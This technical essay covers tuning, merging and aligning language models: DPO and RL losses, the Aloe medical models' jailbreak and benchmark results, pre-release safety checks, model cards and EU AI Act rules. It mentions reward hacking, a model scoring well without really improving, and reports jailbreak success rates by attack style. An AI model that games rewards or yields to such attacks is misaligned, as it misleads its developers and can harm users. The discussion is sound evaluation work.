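Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt. For a prompt x, with a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

L = −log σ(β·log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β·log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

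Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives a response, and π_ref is the probability that the reference model, a fixed copy, gives the same response. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the reference. When training follows a merge, the merged model is the natural choice of reference.

At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log(0.5), or 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and, after some training, the preferred answer has gained 2 in log-probability and the rejected answer has lost 4. The preferred answer is now about 7 times as likely as before, and the rejected answer is about 1/55 as likely. The number inside σ is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.6, and the loss falls to about 0.437.

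The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. If the preferred answer's log-probability fell by 1 and the rejected answer's fell by 7, the gap would still be 6 and the loss would still be 0.437, even though both answers had become less likely and the lost probability had moved to responses that nobody had compared. DPO also doesn't measure truth. Training can lower the loss just as much by favoring the better written of two false answers as by favoring a correct answer over a false one.

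DPO measures changes relative to the merged model, including its faults. If a fault doesn't distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one in any training pair, DPO provides no direct signal to correct it.

Reinforcement learning has the model write new responses during training and scores them. In the standard form that Cohere uses, it maximises the average of

R(x, y) − β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

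where R is the reward for response y, and the second term discourages moving far from the reference. The reward can come from a model of human preferences or from a direct check, such as running a program against tests. Because the responses come from the current model, this method can catch mistakes that a fixed set of pairs doesn't contain. Cohere found that alternating between fixed pairs and fresh responses improved alignment while avoiding regressions. It also reduced reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without really improving.

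When Cohere trained its safety expert, it found that supervised tuning was more efficient at teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, while preference training on fixed pairs was crucial for limiting refusals of harmless ones. It therefore separated examples of requests the model should refuse from those it should help with, including harmless requests that look harmful.

### The Aloe medical models

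The Aloe project at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center is the clearest published example of tuning, merging and then aligning a model. For the first version, Gururajan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 500 million tokens of medical and general instruction data. They used DARE with TIES to merge the result with Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct and a third chat model, then trained the merged model with DPO in two stages.

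The table shows how accuracy on multiple-choice medical tests changed, with Meta's model for comparison.

| Model | Average | MedMCQA | MedQA | CareQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (parent) | 68.9 | 56.8 | 60.5 | 67.6 |
| Aloe after supervised tuning (parent) | 65.2 | 55.8 | 58.9 | 60.8 |
| After merging | 70.3 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.7 |
| After both stages of DPO | 70.3 | 59.1 | 62.3 | 67.6 |

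Gururajan and colleagues note that merging produced the biggest gain, about five points over their own tuned model. However, that model was weaker than Meta's, which was one of the merge's parents, and the merge beat Meta's by only 1.4 points. Most of the gain therefore made up for the ground their tuned model had lost to Meta's. On CareQA, a set of recent exam questions, merging brought the score back to almost exactly Meta's. A Mistral version gained only 0.4 points from merging, so the team continued with the Llama merge.

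DPO changed the average score by less than a tenth of a point. It didn't damage the medical knowledge that these tests measure, but multiple-choice scores don't measure how DPO affected written advice.

The first stage of DPO used about 11,000 general preference pairs. For the second stage, colleagues of the developers attacked the model with 1,198 adversarial prompts, and the classifier Llama Guard 2 picked out the unsafe answers. The team paired these with refusals written by GPT-4 Turbo, then added general preference data so the model wouldn't learn only to refuse. On 477 held-out prompts, attacks succeeded 56% of the time after the first stage and 52% after the second, a difference of about 19 prompts. These figures begin after the first stage, so they don't show whether merging had weakened refusal or how much the general preference data helped.

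The true rates were probably higher. When people reviewed 200 of the model's answers, they disagreed with the classifier on one in five, and in 93% of those disagreements the person found the answer harmful. More than half of the attacks therefore still worked on a model that had been through instruction tuning, merging and two rounds of alignment.

In *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2026) describe a larger second version with the same order of steps. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 base models on about two million examples, then merged each with its developer's official instruct model. The first stage of DPO used 251,956 preference pairs in five equal chunks, with β set to 0.1. The merged model was the reference for the first chunk, and the model trained on each chunk became the reference for the next.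 This lets the model move further from the original merge, because the loss measures only the change since the last chunk. The second stage used only jailbreak data, at half the learning rate.

The table compares the finished models with the official ones. The second column is the official model's share of the merge weights. The last two columns give the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over ten styles of jailbreak.

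| Aloe model | Official share | Medical average, official | Medical average, Aloe | Attacks, official | Attacks, Aloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 67.2 | 67.9 | 17 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 67.0 | 70.4 | 29 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80% | 80.8 | 80.9 | 15 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12% | 80.3 | 82.5 | 14 | 8 |

The Llama models improved on their official versions by less than a point on the medical tests, while the Qwen models gained two to three points. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues suggest that Meta's tuning was already thorough and may have included medical data. Meta's model also has four fifths of the weight in the 70B merge, which could help explain why the two score almost the same.

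The two large models were much safer than their official versions. The 8B model was less safe than Meta's, although it combined Meta's aligned model with its own alignment on a quarter of a million pairs. Attacks built from a scripted conversation succeeded against it 63% of the time, compared with 38% for Meta's model. On the 70B model, the success rate of the same attacks fell from 21% to zero. Safety training can also improve one defence while another gets worse. The 7B model resisted code injection better than Qwen's official version, but prompts containing examples of harmful answers succeeded 36% of the time, up from 20%.

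Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues report minimal over-refusal in a separate test. They also asked 49 doctors to choose between answers that the two large Aloe models and their official counterparts gave to health questions from Reddit. Across 695 choices, the doctors showed no significant preference in any pairing. Alignment after merging therefore seems to have kept the large models about as acceptable as the official ones, but there is no evidence that it made them better.

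None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the alignment stage, because the official models were trained differently from the start. The merged models' attack rates before DPO would be a much better baseline. Without them, it is unclear whether the 8B model's weakness comes from the medical tuning, the merge or the later alignment.

### The cost of each step

In the second version of Aloe, preference training (DPO) took fewer GPU-hours than supervised tuning, but it made up a larger share of the total on the largest model. On the 8B model, supervised tuning took about 548 GPU-hours and the two stages of DPO together took 106. On the 72B model, the figures were about 5,455 and 2,631. The team merged the small models on one GPU and the large ones on CPUs, since a single GPU didn't have enough memory for them.

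Cohere identifies evaluation as the bottleneck, because each candidate merge takes few resources to make but the team tracked about 500 measures of performance. Polishing also depends on having already trained a reward model to rank responses, first on about four million lower-quality comparisons and then on 350,000 high-quality ones. A small team could copy Aloe's procedure more easily than Cohere's, especially because the Aloe researchers released their data.

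### Merging before or after alignment

Some developers merge last in order to recover an ability that tuning has weakened. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 (2025), a three-billion-parameter model, lost some of its ability to handle long documents during later training. Its developers averaged several preference-trained checkpoints, then merged the result with an earlier checkpoint that was still good at long documents. They gave the two models weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The merged weights are

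0.9·θ_aligned + 0.1·θ_early = θ_early + 0.9·(θ_aligned − θ_early)

so the merge keeps 90% of every change made after the early checkpoint, including the preference training. That is a small dilution, and the merge recovered the lost ability. But refusals that depend on a narrow margin could weaken even at 90%, so a safety score from before the merge no longer describes the final model.

The AstroSage team also merged as the last step, but their merge added instruction tuning instead of diluting it. The risk of merging last therefore depends partly on what the other model contributes.

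Alignment after a merge can repair weakened refusals, but it can also damage other abilities. Cohere found that post-training generally reduces performance on long documents and that the loss is hard to recover. Merging an expert with the model it started from restored a significant part of what the expert had lost. Aligning last may therefore cause the same loss on long documents that SmolLM3's final merge was meant to repair. The first version of Aloe ran DPO with a maximum length of 1,024 tokens, and short exam questions wouldn't reveal any loss on longer documents.

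Cohere tried to limit such losses during polishing. Its preference data included maths, code and instruction-following pairs as well as pairs about style. During reinforcement learning, it penalised moving the weights far from the reference while continuing to train on high-quality examples. These precautions are sensible for any merged model with specialist skills.

Cohere's code expert gives some direct support for merging before reinforcement learning. Training was more stable and gave better results when it started from a merged checkpoint rather than a single fine-tuned one. Merging was also useful after reinforcement learning, when Cohere merged the trained expert with its parent checkpoint. For the multilingual expert, averaging runs that differed only in random seed helped slightly after supervised tuning but not after preference training.

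Cohere also reports that polishing had the biggest effect on Command A's ability to respond safely and helpfully, even though both earlier merges included a safety expert. Merging may have diluted the expert's training, which polishing then restored. Polishing may also have helped because it used better data or trained safety and helpfulness together in the final model. The result supports testing and aligning the finished model, but it doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from repairing damage caused by merging.

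### Repairing a fault or hiding it

Later training can repair faults in how the parts of a merged model work together. SOLAR's continued pretraining did this for stacked layers, and training on supervised examples can correct faults in answer format. Preference training can also reduce a measured fault. Li and colleagues' hallucination experiment is the clearest example, because they scored the same merge before and after the training.

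Knowledge lost in merging is hard to restore with further training. A training example can supply one missing date, but it does little for thousands of other facts that nobody tested. Preference data might also teach the merged model to state a wrong date more clearly and politely, which could raise its human ratings without correcting the error.

Damaged reasoning presents a similar problem. During polishing, Cohere prefers maths responses with correct answers over those with wrong ones. This rewards skill that style ratings could miss, but like the scoring rule in the evolutionary search, it can also reward responses that reach the right answer through faulty steps. For code, tests are a stronger check because the program itself has to work.

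Jailbreak training that covers only familiar attacks can hide a model's weakness to others. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues reduced this problem by evaluating with an independent set of attacks. The 7B model's uneven results suggest that some styles of attack can work better than they did on the official model even when the average success rate is lower.

A team could separate repair from general improvement with four scores, by giving one parent and the merged model the same further training and testing each before and after. If the merge gained 12 points and the parent gained 10, most of the improvement would be unrelated to merging. If the parent gained none, repair would be a much more likely explanation, unless the parent had already reached the test's ceiling. The first Aloe study reports three of the four scores for medical knowledge: the tuned parent, the merge, and the merge after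 DPO. It doesn't report a score for the tuned parent after the same DPO. For safety, it reports scores only from after the first round of preference training.

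## Checks before a merged model is released

A merged model is a new set of weights, so test results from its parents or from an earlier version of the same merge don't carry over to it. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), which covers documentation for fine-tuned models, makes the same point about retraining. Developers therefore need to test the exact files that people will download, including any compressed copies, and test again after changing the merge weights or training further.

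Evaluators should run the same tests on the merged model and all its parents, with the same prompts, sampling settings and graders, but with each model's own chat template. A fault that all the parents share probably didn't come from the merge, but it should still count against release because it would affect users.

### Six checks

The first check covers the chat template and stopping behaviour, because a fault in either can lower every later score. It needs only ordinary requests, some in multi-turn conversations. A short program can count the replies that are empty, run to the length limit, contain template markers or go on to write the user's next message. With 200 requests, a fault that affects one reply in fifty has a 98% chance of appearing at least once.

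Someone has to read the steps to check a model's reasoning. Graders who don't know which model wrote an answer mark the first step that doesn't follow, and record separately whether the final answer is right. Suppose a parent and a merged model each solve 50 of 100 problems, but 5 of the parent's wrong answers and 30 of the merged model's are incoherent. Their accuracy is the same, and only grading the steps reveals the incoherence that Akiba and colleagues warned about.

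To test factual accuracy, developers can mix short questions that have known answers with questions about people and places that don't exist, where the right response is to say so. They should count correct, wrong and declined answers separately. They should check longer answers claim by claim and report the percentage of claims that are false, so that answers of different lengths can be compared.

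The calibration check should use the confidence that people or software will rely on, whether that is the model's token probability or a percentage written in its answer. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, can be small even when the model is badly overconfident on some answers. If 900 of 1,000 answers are perfectly calibrated and the other 100 have 95% confidence but only 60% accuracy, the error is just 0.035. People are least likely to verify those 100 answers, so the most confident answers should be checked separately.

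The harmful requests used for testing should range from blatant to subtle and include several styles of jailbreak. Each should be run several times, since a model that samples its output may refuse a request once and comply the next time. If it complies 5% of the time, someone who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of getting an answer. Graders should record whether each response gives usable help as well as whether it refuses, since a response can do both or neither.

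Over-refusal is easiest to measure with pairs of similar prompts, one harmless and one harmful. For example, a good model tells a user which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, but refuses to explain how to poison a neighbour with them.

### Results that should stop a release

The right limits depend on how people will use the model, and developers should set them before they see any results. These would be reasonable for a general-purpose assistant:

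| Check | Stop the release if |
|---|---|
| Template and stopping | more than 1 in 100 ordinary replies runs on, breaks off or contains template markers |
| Reasoning | incoherent answers are more common than in the best parent |
| Facts | a larger share of attempted answers is wrong than in the best parent |
| Calibration | answers with over 90% confidence are right less than 80% of the time, and someone will rely on those figures |
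| Harmful requests | the model gives usable help with a mass-casualty weapon even once, or helps with other harms more often than its safest parent |
| Harmless requests | refusals are more common than in every parent |

A merged model usually loses a little of each parent's best performance, so the comparisons with parents need a margin of acceptable loss. Releasing the model only if the results exclude a loss larger than this margin is safer than releasing it whenever the test finds no significant difference. A test with 30 prompts would rarely find a significant difference, so a model could pass simply because the test was small.

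When two models answer the same prompts, only the prompts on which they differ affect the comparison. Suppose that on 1,000 harmful requests the merged model helps with 12 that its safest parent refused, and refuses 6 that the parent helped with. The net loss is 6 requests, or 0.6 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about

1.96·√(12 + 6)/1,000 = 0.8 points

so the true loss could be as high as 1.4 points. That passes if the developer has agreed to accept a loss of up to 2 points. With the same rates on only 250 requests, the margin of error would be 1.7 points. The loss could then be 2.3 points, and the model would fail.

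### Why benchmark scores are not enough

Standard benchmarks test for few of these faults because most score only a final answer or a chosen option. A good score may also be weaker evidence about the model's other behavior than it appears.

Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, compared what merged models do with what they encode. They merged Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with either its maths or its coding version, using linear averaging, SLERP, task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE with TIES. To measure behaviour, they ran five sets of reasoning and knowledge tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard. To measure the models' internals, they used more than 160 probing tasks. In each task, a simple classifier is used to predict a property of the text, such as a feature of its grammar, from the numbers in the model's last layer. If the classifier succeeds,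 the layer contains information about that property.

The merged models mostly scored between their parents on the benchmarks, and below at least one parent on hard maths. SLERP did best, while TIES and DARE with TIES often scored below both parents. In the probes, however, merged models often encoded more about word and sentence structure than either parent did, especially when the specialist was the maths model.

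The two kinds of score were only weakly correlated. The correlations with benchmark results were strongest for word and sentence structure, but ranged only from 0.14 to 0.33, which means that one score accounts for 2 to 11% of the variation in the other. Sigrist and Waldis call this a weak ranking correlation, though the figures are Pearson correlations, which compare the scores themselves rather than their order. The study covers only ten merges and their parents, so if each correlation uses one score per model, even 0.33 could be due to chance.

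A probe can find information that the model never uses, so a merged model that encodes more information isn't necessarily better to talk to. The study's probes measured linguistic knowledge in English, in one model family, and didn't measure truthfulness or safety. The study is a reason to distrust leaderboard position as a summary of a merged model, but it doesn't support using probes to approve a release.

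### Sampling error and the best of many merges

Every test uses a sample of possible prompts, so every score has a margin of error. For an accuracy p on n problems, the 95% margin is about 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n). The evolved weight merge in the Akiba study solved 52% of 250 Japanese maths problems, which gives

1.96·√(0.52 × 0.48/250) = 0.062

or about 6 points either way. On a new set of similar problems, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 58%. The best fine-tuned parent scored 43.2%. If the two results were independent, the margin on their difference would be 8.7 points, so the merge's lead of 8.8 points is only just outside it. Comparing the models problem by problem would probably give a narrower margin.

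A model can also get a perfect safety score and still give harmful answers. Suppose it gives no harmful answers to 500 prompts. If its true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. The test therefore can't rule out a rate of up to 0.6%, or 6,000 harmful answers per million such requests. The calculation also doesn't cover attacks unlike those in the test.

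Choosing the merge with the best test score inflates the winner's apparent accuracy. If 1,000 merges all have a true accuracy of 50% and are tested on the same 250 problems, each score has a standard error of 3.2 points. The highest of 1,000 independent scores lies about 3.2 standard errors above the average, so the winner would appear to solve about 60% of the problems. With 20 merges, it would appear to solve about 56%. The inflation is smaller in practice because similar merges tend to solve the same problems.

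The remedy is to choose the merge on one set of problems and test it once on another, as the Akiba team did. Safety tests need the same separation. If a developer keeps adjusting a merge until it passes a fixed set of harmful prompts, those prompts have been used to select the merge, and passing them is weak evidence of how it will respond to new ones.

Public leaderboards can create the same bias across a whole community. Song and Zheng report that merged models have reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard. If people submit many merges and use the highest scorers as parents for the next round, each round selects for luck on the same fixed questions. It also selects for habits that suit the test, such as a particular answer format, and for parents that have trained on the questions. The luck disappears on new questions, and the other advantages may too. Some merges really are better than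 their parents, but a high ranking doesn't distinguish them from merges that benefited from this selection.

### What a model card should record

A model card is the document that accompanies a model on a site such as Hugging Face. For a merge, it should let a reader work out which training the model has been through and repeat the tests. That requires:

- the exact version of every parent, and their common ancestor
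- each parent's training stages, including any removal of refusals
- the licences of the parents and, where known, of their training data
- the merge method, merge weights, densities and layer order, and the source of the tokenizer and chat template
- how many candidate merges the developer tried, and which data decided between them
- any training after the merge
- the tests run, with the number of prompts and the parents' scores
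- the tests omitted

MergeKit's recipe file contains most of the merge settings, so publishing it takes almost no effort. It doesn't describe how the parent models were trained, which matters just as much. The last item is useful because readers may otherwise assume that a problem left unmentioned, such as over-refusal or jailbreaks, didn't occur.

Few cards come close to this. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, found cards in 66.4% of about three million Hugging Face model repositories, but did not check whether the cards had any useful content. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports a similar share and a median card length of about 238 words. In *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), about 74% of the models studied had no evaluation information. Over 90% of the 100 cards in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) described the model's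 architecture, but few discussed safety evaluation or limitations in any depth.

Popular models have better documentation, though it still lacks detail on safety. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models. Of these, 498 had a model card, 425 an explicit licence and 106 an acceptable use policy. They counted 376 with safety-specific fields, but they searched by keyword, so a general warning that the model may produce harmful content could be counted. Such warnings often lack the test conditions and observed failures that would make them useful. They also found that developers rarely disclose in any standard way which other models shaped a model's alignment.

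That omission is especially serious for merges, since a reader who doesn't know the parents can't tell whether one of them was unaligned. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, 2026) reports that uploaders leave more than half of the fields for licence and reuse method empty. The reuse method distinguishes a merge from a fine-tuned or compressed model. These surveys cover all kinds of models, so merges could be better or worse documented than the figures suggest.

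A long model card can also be misleading. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) notes that the cards of derived models, including merges, often extend the original model's card. If a merge's card copies a parent's safety results, those results come from tests on a different model. Licence labels can be misleading in a similar way. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) recommends tracing the licences of the training datasets as well, but only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare those datasets in their metadata.

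In the survey reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), model users' top choices of remedy included a mandatory model card template and compulsory disclosure of parent models, while publishers preferred naming rules, version numbers and diagrams of a model's ancestry.

The weights themselves can partly verify what a card claims. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, describe a tool that compares small samples of weights from a merge and its suspected parents. In the running example, the parents' changes at one position are +0.12 and −0.04, and the merged change is +0.04. Calling the two merge weights α and β,

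0.12α − 0.04β = 0.04

which has many solutions. Now suppose that at a second position the parents' changes are +0.02 and +0.10, and the merged change is +0.06. Then 0.02α + 0.10β = 0.06 as well, and only α = β = 0.5 satisfies both equations. The tool looks for the best fit across about half a million positions.

In tests on merges with published recipes, the method recovered the merge weights of a DARE with TIES merge to within 0.011. It reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7B model, whose full download is about 15 gigabytes. It can't break down layer stacks, and it can identify a parent only if someone includes that model in the comparison. A correct list of parents doesn't show which tests the developer ran.

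### European rules on modified models

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of the result only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

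A merge without further training uses almost no compute, so on this criterion its developer would not become a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* supports that reading, since it says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they pass the one-third threshold.

This conclusion is provisional, however. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a legal commentary, stresses that whether a change is significant is still judged case by case. The Commission chose compute as its measure because it expects modifications that use a lot of compute to change a model significantly. Merging gives reason to doubt the reverse, that modifications using little compute change a model only slightly. Without further training, the Akiba merge became much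 better at Japanese maths than any of its parents. A gain in one skill may not count as significant for a general-purpose model, but a merge that removed most refusals might.

The European Commission's guidelines also don't specify whether the compute used to train the parent models counts in the one-third test. The Commission names weight merging explicitly and counts this compute towards the merged model's cumulative total. That total helps determine whether a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations. If the same compute counted in the one-third test, merging two similar models could easily exceed that test's threshold, because training the second parent took about as much compute as training the first.

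Small merges are far below the systemic-risk threshold. The guidelines estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore comes to 7.2 × 10²³ operations, about a fourteenth of the threshold. The guidelines don't specify whether a pretraining run shared by several parents counts once or once per parent, but at this size a merge would need about fourteen parents for the difference to matter.

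Someone who becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only the modification. Providers of free and open-source models are also exempt from some documentation duties, but a model whose licence bars commercial use doesn't qualify. If one parent's licence has this restriction and the merge must keep it, the merge loses the exemption.

Separate rules apply to high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, starting in December 2027 at the earliest, the provider of a high-risk system containing a fine-tuned model will have to state the accuracy users can expect. A company that builds a merged model into such a system will probably need its own test results, regardless of who counts as the model's provider.
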